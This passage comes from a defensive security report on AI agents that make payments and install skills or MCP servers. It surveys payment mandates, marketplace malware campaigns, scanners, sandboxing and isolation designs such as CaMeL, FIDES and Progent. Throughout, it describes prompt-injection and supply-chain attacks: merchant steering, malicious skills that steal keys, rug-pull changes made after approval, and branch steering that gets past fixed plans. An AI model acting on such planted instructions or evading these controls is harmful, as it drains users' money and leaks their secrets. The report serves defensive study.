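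The researchers conclude that stating a budget removes unnecessary questions without weakening the protection, but that seems too generous. If a budget counts as permission to spend up to that amount, a merchant could steer the agent from a $120 printer to a $199 one under a $200 budget, and the user would apparently get no warning. The budget would still limit how much the office could overpay. A-VIP also misses a promoted product that costs no more than the alternatives, and it does not protect a user who confirms every prompt.

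### x402 and wallet limits

AP2 was designed for card payments, but it also has an extension for x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay for web pages and data. When an agent requests a paid resource, the server replies with a price and a recipient. The agent signs an authorisation to pay in a stablecoin (a digital token that tracks a currency such as the dollar). A third party called a facilitator then submits the authorisation to the blockchain.

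With a card, the bank that issued the payment token can check the merchant, amount and expiry before any money moves. On a blockchain, the only automatic check is by the code of the token being transferred, which has access to what the wallet signed but not to the mandate. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the mandate's terms with those the wallet signs. A signature in x402's main scheme fixes the recipient, the exact amount and the time window, but not which order the payment is for or who may submit it.

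In a sample of 26,653 such authorisations on Coinbase's Base network, anyone holding the signature could have submitted 98.7% of them, but the risk is limited because the money could go only to the signed recipient. The more likely problem is that a merchant applies the payment to a different order with the same price. A wallet can prevent this by including a code that identifies the order in the signature. Some older methods restrict payments far less. An unlimited token approval, for instance, fixes neither the recipient nor the total.

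*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and real x402 payments. Nine of the models fell for a seller's trap at least once. Repeat charges and quotes above the list price made up 79% of these cases. An x402 signature doesn't prevent either, and a stronger signature wouldn't, because the agent signs each payment as the seller presents it. A total budget would limit repeat charges, and ordinary code could compare each quote with the list price.

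| Control | Who enforces it | What it limits | What a misled agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate with limits | Credential provider and merchant | Amount, recipients, dates and, for repeat purchases, the total | Make a bad purchase within the limits |
| x402 signature | The token's code | Recipient, amount and time window of one payment | Sign a payment to the attacker, or sign too many |
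| Circle wallet policy | Circle | Spending per transaction, day, week and month, and permitted addresses | Spend up to the cap, or raise it if the agent can read the passcode |

A list of approved addresses can stop a mistake that even a capable model makes. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes 20 runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 or a Claude Haiku model operated a cryptocurrency wallet, with injections in six of the ten tasks. The models resisted most of the injections, but both proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a service for moving tokens between blockchains) they had found in the documentation. An address list outside the model blocked the deposit. In a scripted version of the same attack, two language-model reviewers approved it. The agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful or less. One run per model and task is also too few to estimate how often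 such attacks succeed.

### Who bears the loss

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes AP2's aim as supplying evidence that helps payment networks set their own rules on liability. In a dispute, the parties can combine the mandates and receipts to show what the user approved and what each company received.

Liability under existing payment law depends mostly on whether a payment was authorised, and prompt injection makes that hard to determine. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, often to $50 if the consumer promptly reports a lost or stolen card or code. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means to access the account, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

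If an attacker uses an agent to steal a consumer's bank password and then makes a transfer with it, the transfer looks unauthorised in the usual sense. If the attacker instead gets the agent to make the transfer, the bank can argue that the consumer gave the agent access and must accept what it did. The consumer can reply that the attacker initiated the transfer through the agent and was never given access. The wording of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Congress passed in 1978, doesn't clearly favour either side.

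Credit cards raise the same difficulty. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use isn't unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent that the cardholder has set up to shop has at least some authority. Cardholders also have a separate right to dispute charges for goods that never arrived or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, which could help with some altered orders.

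The office would probably be worse off than a consumer, because neither the Act's protections nor most consumer rules cover business accounts. American states apply Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code to business bank transfers. If the bank and the customer agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss, even if nobody authorised the order. The main exception is for fraud by someone who had no access to the customer's systems and no role in its payments. A false refund that the office's own agent submitted with a valid credential is unlikely to qualify for this exception.

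Factual steering is even harder to recover from. The office authorised the agent to buy a printer, and the merchant delivered it at the advertised price. The office could return it or complain that the merchant lied about the cheaper model, but its bank has no unauthorised payment to refund. The signed mandates would support the merchant's case because they show that the purchase met the office's conditions.

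With cryptocurrency, there may be no bank to ask for a refund. Most of the money taken from Grok's wallet came back only because the attacker returned it, and the rest remained in dispute.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card networks' joint standards body, is developing a way for merchants, card issuers and networks to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, which they don't routinely share now. This could settle whether an agent exceeded its instructions, but not who should pay when a third party tricked the agent into a payment that its instructions allowed. Breckenridge and colleagues note that some banks have begun to block agents or limit them to reading account information, because the banks can't tell an authorised agent from a rogue one.

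## Checking skills and MCP servers before and after installation

Checks on skills and servers are meant to keep hostile ones away from the agent, while mandates and spending limits contain the damage after an agent has gone wrong. These checks could stop attacks that begin when someone installs a skill or connects a server, but not those that arrive in an email or a support ticket.

### From author to agent

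A skill's author usually puts the folder in a public code repository or uploads it to a marketplace. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, that collect skills from public repositories without requiring a security review.

ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, does more. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, set out its process as of May 2026:

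1. The publisher uploads the skill or links to its source.
2. Three scanners examine it. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines, a static analyser looks for dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what the instructions would have an agent do.
3. A review system called ClawScan, which mostly uses GPT-5.5, weighs the scanners' results and the publisher's details. It rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.
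4. ClawHub writes a "skill card" documenting the skill and adds the skill to its catalogue. A digital signature at this stage was only a proposal.

All of these checks come before publication. A skill that arrives inside a downloaded project, the route Datadog Security Labs described, skips them entirely.

Some MCP servers are packages that users download from general software registries such as npm and PyPI. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) points out that these servers inherit the registries' old problems, including compromised maintainer accounts. Other servers run on the publisher's machines, and the user gets only an address. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP Registry (16.0%) listed a remote address but no package or source repository, so an outside reviewer has no code to inspect.

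### ClawHavoc

In February 2026, Koi Security (2026), which sells tools for monitoring such marketplaces, published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It classified 341 as malicious and attributed 335 of those to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation and posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and Google Workspace tools. Another 29 used likely misspellings of the names of ClawHub's own software. Each skill listed a fake prerequisite for the user to install. On a Mac, the prerequisite was Atomic Stealer, commercial malware that collects saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, it was a keylogger.

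ClawHavoc was only partly prompt injection. In the instructions Koi published, the user is meant to download a file or paste a command, although an agent with a command line could do either. A model that refused to install the prerequisite wouldn't have protected a user who installed it by hand.

The six other malicious skills worked differently. Two of them were prediction-market tools that appeared to work but opened a back door during ordinary searches. Another was a weather skill that sent the agent's file of keys to an outside address.

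By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824. ClawHub had grown faster, to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to less than 8%. Koi counted published skills, not victims, so its audit doesn't measure how much damage the malicious skills did.

### What the surveys counted

Other surveys give figures from 0.3% to 38%, largely because they count different things.

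| Skills examined | Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31,132 from two marketplaces, December 2025 | Mostly academic researchers | "Vulnerable" skills | 26.1% |
| The same | The same | Skills with a high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| 2,857 on ClawHub, early 2026 | Security vendor | Malicious skills | 11.9% |
| 3,984, mostly on ClawHub, February 2026 | Security vendor | Skills that scanners rated critical | 13.4% |
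| The same | The same | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| 67,453 on ClawHub, May 2026 | OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA | Skills that ClawScan rated suspicious | 37.8% |
| The same | The same | Skills that ClawScan rated malicious | 0.3% |

The 26.1% is the share of skills that Liu and colleagues call "vulnerable", a term they use for deliberately malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intended it. A script that doesn't specify which version of a library it needs can count, as can a legitimate tool for testing a company's defences, so the figure is not the share of skills that attack their users. The 5.2% is closer to a measure of malice, since it covers patterns such as hidden instructions and key harvesting, but the researchers inferred intent from the pattern and didn't confirm it for each skill.

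The 3,984 skills come from a survey by the security company Snyk, which sells a skill scanner. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills, far fewer than the 341 Koi reported on the same marketplace at about the same time. The firms may have used different copies of the marketplace. Snyk's reviewers may also have confirmed only some of the attacks among the 534 skills their scanners rated critical, a group large enough to include all 341.

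Snyk's scanners also flagged 8.7% of ClawHub's skills for direct access to money, such as a bank account or a trading platform, and 17.7% for bringing in third-party content. Neither trait is malicious in itself, but an agent with one skill of each kind can let a stranger spend its owner's money.

ClawScan's 0.3% in May is about a fortieth of Koi's rate in February. Koi had reported its findings for removal, which should have lowered the rate, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because ClawScan is an automated reviewer and Koi's researchers checked their findings themselves.

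The most recent survey, by the vendor OX Security, covered 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, including npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers that OX flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code during installation or loading. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% ran code during installation or loading, and 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out. Because these percentages cover only flagged components, they don't show how common such components are overall. They suggest that a scanner that checks only for malicious code would miss much of the problem.

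### Pattern rules and language-model review

The simplest scanners search a skill's text and code for known warning signs, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. These scanners are fast and always give the same result for the same skill, but they can't distinguish malicious from legitimate uses of the same operation. For example, many legitimate scripts read environment variables, and so do scripts that steal keys.

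Liu and colleagues measured the trade-off between missed vulnerabilities and false alarms on 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 63 of them vulnerable. Pattern rules alone found 91.2% of the vulnerable skills, but only 71.4% of the skills they flagged were vulnerable. The full system added other detectors and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review whatever they flagged. It found fewer of the vulnerable skills (52 of 63, or 82.5%), but 86.7% of its flags were correct. Four of its eight false alarms were genuine security tools. Across three runs, 94.5% of the model's verdicts stayed the same.

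Language models rejected most of the poisoned skills in SKILL-INJECT, but they did less well on a real marketplace. In *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two people with software security experience judged whether each of 180 ClawHub skills needed human review, without seeing the scanners' results. With the sample weighted to match the pool it came from, ClawHub's language-model scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that needed review, VirusTotal 25% and the static analyser 22%. The reviewers thought 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged also needed review.

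These rates don't measure the share of attacks caught, because a skill could need review for a privacy problem or a risky payment step without being malicious. The sample also came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to the scanned version. Still, the rates show that a "clean" label on ClawHub is weak evidence that a skill is safe. User feedback can't make up for this, since 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had no stars and no comments.

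The scanners rarely agree, which makes it hard to combine them. Koc and colleagues found that 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, and that only 0.69% of skills in the marketplace were flagged by all three. *Context Matters* (2026) also reports low agreement among five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, skills.sh.

On ClawHub, VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. But SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawScan rated suspicious. VirusTotal checks files for known malware, whereas SkillSpector checks for instructions that give an agent too much power. ClawScan's verdicts partly depend on these two scanners, so the verdicts can't be used to judge which scanner is right.

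A marketplace that blocked only the skills all three scanners flagged would therefore let most bad ones through. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would remove 39% of the listings in Xiong and Zhang's data. Sending flagged skills to a human reviewer avoids both problems, but reviewers would have had to check about 24,000 skills.

A determined attacker can also evade these checks. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) disguised working malicious skills so that more than 90% got past each of the eight install-time scanners it tested.

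### Judging a server by its descriptions

A reviewer who can't see a remote server's code can still read its tool descriptions and check them for planted instructions, as Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner did. Zhang and colleagues instead used tool descriptions to find non-malicious tools that would pass a stranger's text to the model.

The MCPSEC system uses a language model to work out what data a tool must handle to perform its stated function. For example, a tool for returning the comments on a bug report must fetch text that other people wrote, however it is implemented. MCPSEC then assesses who could write that text and whether it would reach the agent's model in a form that could carry an instruction.

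MCPSEC found 94 of the 95 tools that the researchers confirmed as vulnerable, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. The researchers designed it to flag any risk that a tool's description makes plausible, so it misses few vulnerable tools but may also flag tools that later tests clear. A company could use the results to decide which tools to withhold from an agent that can make payments.

The method assumes that the descriptions are true and complete. A hostile currency converter's description could be accurate but omit that the tool also records everything the agent sends.

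### Running a skill in a sandbox

A reviewer can run a skill somewhere safe and watch what it does, rather than judge it by how it looks. SkillDetonate, a system built by Ji and colleagues, gives the skill to a real agent inside an isolated container and records which files the agent and its programs open, what they write and where they connect.

The container holds no real secrets. When something tries to read a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, SkillDetonate returns a unique marker in place of the contents. It then follows the marker through the agent's context and tracks which programs and files the data passes through, even if a program compresses or encrypts it. If the skill produces new instructions while it runs, SkillDetonate gives those to the agent too.

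A skill fails the check if data from a sensitive file goes to an unapproved network address, or if the skill writes outside permitted folders or installs and runs programs from untrusted sources.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks, based on Jia and colleagues' malicious skills | 97% detected |
| 622 real malicious skills | 87% detected |
| Harmless skills | 2% wrongly flagged |
| Average time per skill | 153 seconds, against 21 for the static scanner in the same test |

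Tracking the data reduces false alarms. Without it, SkillDetonate still caught almost as many attacks, but it flagged 16% of harmless skills, because many legitimate skills open a sensitive file or use the network.

Most of the real attacks that the sandbox test missed were skills whose malicious instructions the agent read but didn't follow. Others needed a server or an account that the test environment lacked. A sandbox can detect only what happens during the test, and a user's agent may behave differently with another model or request.

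The 87% detection rate was measured on a somewhat favourable sample. The researchers started with 703 real malicious skills and kept those whose effects they could reproduce in a single Linux container. This excluded 81 skills, including any that work only on a Mac or on Windows. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its detection rate would have been about 77%.

The 2% false-positive rate comes from three errors in 150 tests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 6%. Even if it is 2%, the share of flagged skills that are false alarms depends on how many skills are malicious. The table applies SkillDetonate's rates to a marketplace of 10,000 skills.

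| Share of skills that are malicious | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (Koi's first audit) | 1,044 of 1,200 | 176 | 86% |
| 0.3% (ClawScan's verdicts) | 26 of 30 | 199 | 12% |

In the second case, a marketplace that automatically removed flagged skills would remove nearly eight harmless ones for every malicious one. Flagging would still greatly help human reviewers, who would have 225 skills to examine instead of 10,000.

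Neither of SkillDetonate's rules covers payments. If an invoice skill told the bookkeeping agent to pay the wrong account through an approved payment service, the agent would leak no secret and change no forbidden file, so the skill would probably pass.

### Changes after approval

Every method so far examines a skill or server at one moment, but the agent uses it later. Invariant Labs exploited this gap in its first WhatsApp demonstration, where the server changed a tool's description after the user had approved it. Koc and colleagues call this a "rug pull", the common name for it.

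Skills that fetch text from outside addresses have the same weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook that checks the site every few hours for new versions of its instructions. Whoever runs the site can give new orders to every agent that has the skill. The Snyk team found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills relied on unverifiable outside code or instructions, compared with 21% of confirmed malicious skills.

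A skill can also become dangerous after installation through the software libraries it uses, which is harder to notice. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* gives the example of a skill with a harmless script that uses a harmless library but doesn't specify a version. The agent downloads the latest version each time it runs the script. If the library's owner later publishes a malicious version, every agent with the skill will run it.

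The security company AIR publicly demonstrated the gap in June 2026. Its researchers wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which designs a web page with Google's design tool Stitch after a short interview. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that the skill told the agent to consult the Stitch documentation, treat it as authoritative and install what it required. This is sensible advice for a new tool, but the link went to a site that AIR controlled, not to Google's.

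AIR then promoted the skill through a marketplace and an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). After the checks, AIR changed the page behind the link. The new instructions only collected the user's email address, but they could have made the agent install malware.

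AIR, which sells security products, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts (The Hacker News, 2026). Hoppe could verify other parts of the story from GitHub, where the skill was still in a public collection in September. The demonstration doesn't depend on the exact number, because the files the scanners examined were harmless. Running the skill in a sandbox before AIR changed the page would have found nothing either. A reviewer could have caught the problem by checking who owned the linked site.

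### What pinning, hashes and signatures establish

Four controls address changes after approval.

| Control | What it establishes | Does it stop a later change to the skill's files? | Does it stop a change to a linked page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The user gets the version they chose | Yes, if nobody can replace that version | No |
| Content hash | The files are identical to the approved ones | Yes | No |
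| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed these files | Only if the person making the change lacks the key | No |
| Re-approval | Someone accepted the new version | Only if the reviewer notices the problem | No, unless the check includes the page |

Pinning means installing a specific version instead of the newest one. For a stricter check, the host can compute a content hash of the skill's files when the user approves them and again before each use. If even one character has changed, the hashes differ, and the host can refuse to load the skill until someone has looked at the new version.

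The work of approving each new version of a skill depends on how often the skill changes. Huang and colleagues, who counted the skills on GitHub, also traced the history of 84,200 skills that had more than three recorded changes. Most needed little maintenance, and frequent changes occurred mainly in a small group of complex skills tied to particular software projects. Approval should therefore be manageable for a typical skill but tedious for those that developers rely on most.

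Pinning can also leave a user with a flaw that the author has since fixed. That risk may be smaller than it sounds, since Huang and colleagues found that few of the security changes developers made lowered the risk that scanners reported. But the scanners are unreliable, so some of those changes may have helped without affecting the score.

Neither pinning nor a hash would have stopped AIR, because the skill's files never changed. A hash detects changes only in the files it covers, so the skill's author would have to put the documentation in the skill's folder and specify exact versions of any libraries. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend such self-contained skills, with the marketplace handling updates. Skills that need current information, such as exchange rates, can't be self-contained.

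A host can also hash an MCP server's tool descriptions and ask for approval when they change, which would have exposed the altered description in the WhatsApp demonstration. But a remote server's operator can change the server's code without changing the descriptions, and the host can't hash code it never receives. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 67% of the servers in OX's findings ran on infrastructure that their publishers controlled.

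A signature links the files to a key, and a provenance record can show which repository and build system produced them. This information helps users spot an impostor, such as a skill with almost the same name as a well-known one. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* notes that npm took until 2023 to make provenance records generally available and until 2025 to add trusted publishing. MCP servers distributed through npm can use these controls, so its claim that agent add-ons have none is too broad, but ClawHub's signatures were still only a proposal in May.

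A valid signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest or still controls the key. Someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised Cline release, and an attacker with a stolen signing key could likewise produce valid signatures. Xiong and Zhang point out more generally that signed provenance and integrity checks each certify something narrow, not safety.

These controls work best when a safe skill or server later becomes malicious, which may not be the usual case. In OX's data, 82% of the malicious MCP servers were already malicious in the first version the company saw. If the office's currency converter was one of them, pinning it would only keep the agent on the same malicious version.

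## Keeping untrusted text away from the agent's decisions

Checks at installation can't catch everything, so other defences are designed on the assumption that some attack will eventually fool the model, and they limit what the model can do when that happens. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out the principle behind most of these defences: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so each of these defences removes some of the agent's abilities.

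### One model that plans and one that reads

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, decides what to do and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

The privileged model has to use the quarantined model's results without reading them, so ordinary software stores each result under a variable name. If the office manager asks the agent to reply to the printing firm, the quarantined model finds the firm's address in the email and the software stores it as VAR1. The privileged model writes a call that sends a message to VAR1, and the software fills in the address just before making the call.

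An instruction hidden in the email can still change the quarantined model's output, but that model can only return a wrong value, which the privileged model never reads.

### An invoice payment under CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in March 2025, is the best-known version of this design. Its privileged model writes a complete program, in a restricted form of Python, before the agent reads anything. If the manager asked the agent to pay the printing firm's latest invoice, the program might look like this:

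```
email   = find_latest_email(sender="printing firm")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Which account should we pay?", email)
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("How much is due?", email)
make_payment(account, amount)
```

CaMeL then handles the payment as follows:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the email. It attaches labels that record where the email came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
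2. The quarantined model extracts the account number and the amount. Both values inherit the email's labels.
3. Before making the payment, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that examines the labels on the account number and the amount, then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a line in the email asks the reader to forward last month's bank statements. The quarantined model might try to obey, but the program has no step that forwards anything. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

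If an impostor sends the email with a different account number, only the policy can stop the payment. The email contains no injected instruction, the quarantined model extracts the number correctly, and the program does what the manager asked. A policy that accepts account numbers only from the manager or the office's supplier records will refuse the call because the number is labeled as coming from an email.

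The policy can't reject everything from the email, though, because the amount also comes from there. A workable rule might require the account number to come from the supplier records but accept an amount from the email up to a limit. Someone has to write such a rule for each sensitive tool, and a rule that is too strict will block genuine invoices.

### CaMeL's results

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's original results. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, 1 of 963 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 62.5% to 81.4% of the tasks, depending on the setting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only about half the tasks in three settings and 1.4% of those in travel.

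In later tests, CaMeL still blocked nearly all attacks but completed fewer tasks than in the original tests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own defence completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) reports that, on GPT-4.1 with CaMeL's policies switched on, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 37.0% of its tasks while under attack. Both papers propose rival systems, and their models and set-ups differ from the original ones, so CaMeL itself may not account for the whole drop in completed tasks.

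Policies probably explain much of it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that enabling CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. Readers of other CaMeL results therefore need to know whether the policies were on. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, ran CaMeL with no policies because any choice among the many possible ones would have been arbitrary, and without policies the agent would pay the impostor.

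CaMeL also does little about harm that doesn't start with planted text. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate only from 17.2% to 15.9% with DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2. The undefended models also behaved unsafely in 24.6% of runs without any attack, so much of what this benchmark measures is probably the models' own poor judgement.

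### Integrity and secrecy labels in FIDES

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin and secrecy and blocks actions that would mix the labels in forbidden ways. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system built on the same idea. Its planning model chooses one action at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance, and the software tracks the labels on everything the model has read.

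In its simplest form, FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The office's data might have these:

| Data | Integrity | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Trusted | Public |
| Supplier records | Trusted | Secret |
| A web page with exchange rates | Untrusted | Public |
| The printing firm's email | Untrusted | Secret |
| A summary of the web page and the supplier records | Untrusted | Secret |

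The last row shows how labels combine. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted, and anything derived from secret data is secret. If L stands for an integrity label and ⊔ for this way of combining labels, FIDES allows a payment only when:

L(choice of tool) ⊔ L(account) ⊔ L(amount) = trusted

FIDES treats the whole payment call as untrusted, and blocks it, if any part of the call is untrusted, including the choice of tool. If the planning model has read the printing firm's email, all its later decisions are untrusted, so FIDES would block the payment even if the account number came from the supplier records.

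An agent that read one email would therefore lose its payment tool for the rest of the task. To avoid this, FIDES puts untrusted text into variables, as Willison proposed, and gives the planning model only the variables' names. An operator can also relax the rule for some arguments. For example, a messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message.

Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on what a variable contains, for instance whether an email includes a meeting request. FIDES can query a quarantined model about the variable and restrict its output to yes or no. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy can allow the answer into the planning model's context. The email's author can still cause a false "yes", but can't use it to introduce a new kind of action.

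A separate rule protects secrets. A label can list the people who may read a piece of data, instead of just marking it "secret" or "public". If the manager and the accountant may read a report, and the manager and the printing firm may read an email, only the manager may read a summary of both. FIDES would stop the agent from sending that summary to the printing firm.

In AgentDojo, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 injections. FIDES with its policies carried out three by AgentDojo's count, but the researchers reviewed these by hand and excluded them all, leaving zero. The excluded cases included attacks that change what the agent writes without changing its tool calls, so the zero count doesn't mean that the agent's answers were always reliable.

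FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an unprotected agent and 37.5% for an ordinary agent under the same policies. A better planning model helped in some settings. For example, replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1 raised the completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and CaMeL's privileged model also relies on them when it writes its program, so neither system is designed to stop tool poisoning. If the office's currency converter had a malicious description, the planning model would receive that text as part of its trusted instructions. The office would therefore still need to check descriptions separately.

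### Rules for each task in Progent

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the current task requires a given tool call, rather than tracking where data has been. Before every call, ordinary software checks the tool name and arguments against a list of rules and blocks the call if no rule allows it.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. For the invoice, it might allow the agent to search for mail from the printing firm and make one payment. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the rules. Progent uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, to check whether each change adds permissions or only removes them. It requires approval for changes that add permissions and automatically applies those that only remove them. If an email led the model to propose a rule for forwarding bank statements, Progent would ask for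 approval because the rule would add a permission.

Narrowing an agent's permissions can be unsafe when the details come from untrusted text. Suppose the first rules allow a payment to any account because the request doesn't give an account number. After reading the impostor's email, the model could narrow the rule to the impostor's account. The solver would correctly find that this adds no permission, and Progent would apply the change without asking. Taking the account number from the supplier records at the start would prevent this.

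On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept task completion close to that of an unprotected agent. In that test, the researchers automatically approved every added permission to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and the additions, the rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of changes added permissions, so review may be manageable, though a hostile request could easily be among those changes.

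On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools for the task. The researchers believe that even a person would struggle to spot the malicious ones without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

Attacks on Progent succeeded more often in the *Kairos* test than in the original one. With GPT-4.1, 5.4% of attacks succeeded against Progent, compared with 0.4% against CaMeL, but Progent completed 70.2% of tasks under attack, nearly twice CaMeL's 37.0%. Progent is also easier to add to existing software. Shi and colleagues connected it to LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the coding agent OpenHands, and around 1% of attacks succeeded in each, though in benchmark tests rather than live use.

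### Six patterns and what they give up

A developer with a narrow task may not need a general system. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for restricting an agent.

| Pattern | How it works | What remains possible, or what the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can't act on anything it finds |
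| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted text | False data can still fill in the arguments |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | A document can get itself misclassified |
| Two models | A privileged model plans and a quarantined one reads | The quarantined model can return false values |
| Code, then execute | The privileged model writes a program, as in CaMeL | False values can still pass through the program |
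| Context minimisation | The host removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Text from other sources needs a separate defence |

In their map-reduce example, which suits office work well, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model examines each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can therefore only get a malicious file included in the email, which they could also do by sending an invoice. If one model read all the files, instructions in a malicious file could make it send something else.

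The office could use different patterns for different jobs. An action selector would suit a chatbot that only directs customers to the right form, but not the bookkeeping agent, which has to read a disputed bill before deciding what to do.

### False data in a permitted step

A fixed plan can still lead to the wrong result if an attacker controls the information it uses. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model never sees the screen, so it has to plan in advance for whatever might appear. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran. The best agents retained up to 57% of the performance of unprotected frontier models.

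One common branch handles cookie pop-ups. The researchers put a fake pop-up in an advertisement, and the quarantined model returned the fake button as the one to click. Clicking it took the agent to the attacker's site. Every step was in the program, but the attacker had chosen which branch ran and where the click landed. Foerster and colleagues call this attack "branch steering".

Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code didn't reliably prevent the attack, because an attacker can alter both. Small changes to an image also made the quarantined model give a plausible but wrong answer. Policies are harder to write for agents that click on a screen, because "click at this position" means something different on each page, whereas "pay this account" always means the same thing.

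*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a system called COBRA, which checks the web requests that the agent's clicks produce. In one test, COBRA limited the agent to approved sites. This stopped all five attacks that contacted another site, but all 14 that misused an approved site succeeded. One of these 14 tried to add a key giving outside access to a repository on a code-hosting site, where the agent had permission to read issues and post comments. When COBRA also limited which operations the agent could perform on each site, it blocked all 19 attacks and allowed all the legitimate work.

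This goes further than a list of permitted network destinations, but it can't detect a false statement within a permitted operation. If the agent is allowed to post comments and a planted web page gives it the wrong facts, the request will look normal. A-VIP had the same problem with false claims about products.

### Gaps in the guarantees

Labels protect data only where the software tracks them correctly. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL that depends on a branch the program doesn't take. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes", then changes it to "no" if the bank balance is low. When the change happens, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. When the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" and keeps its public label, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. A later step can then leak this by sending an email that depends on the variable.

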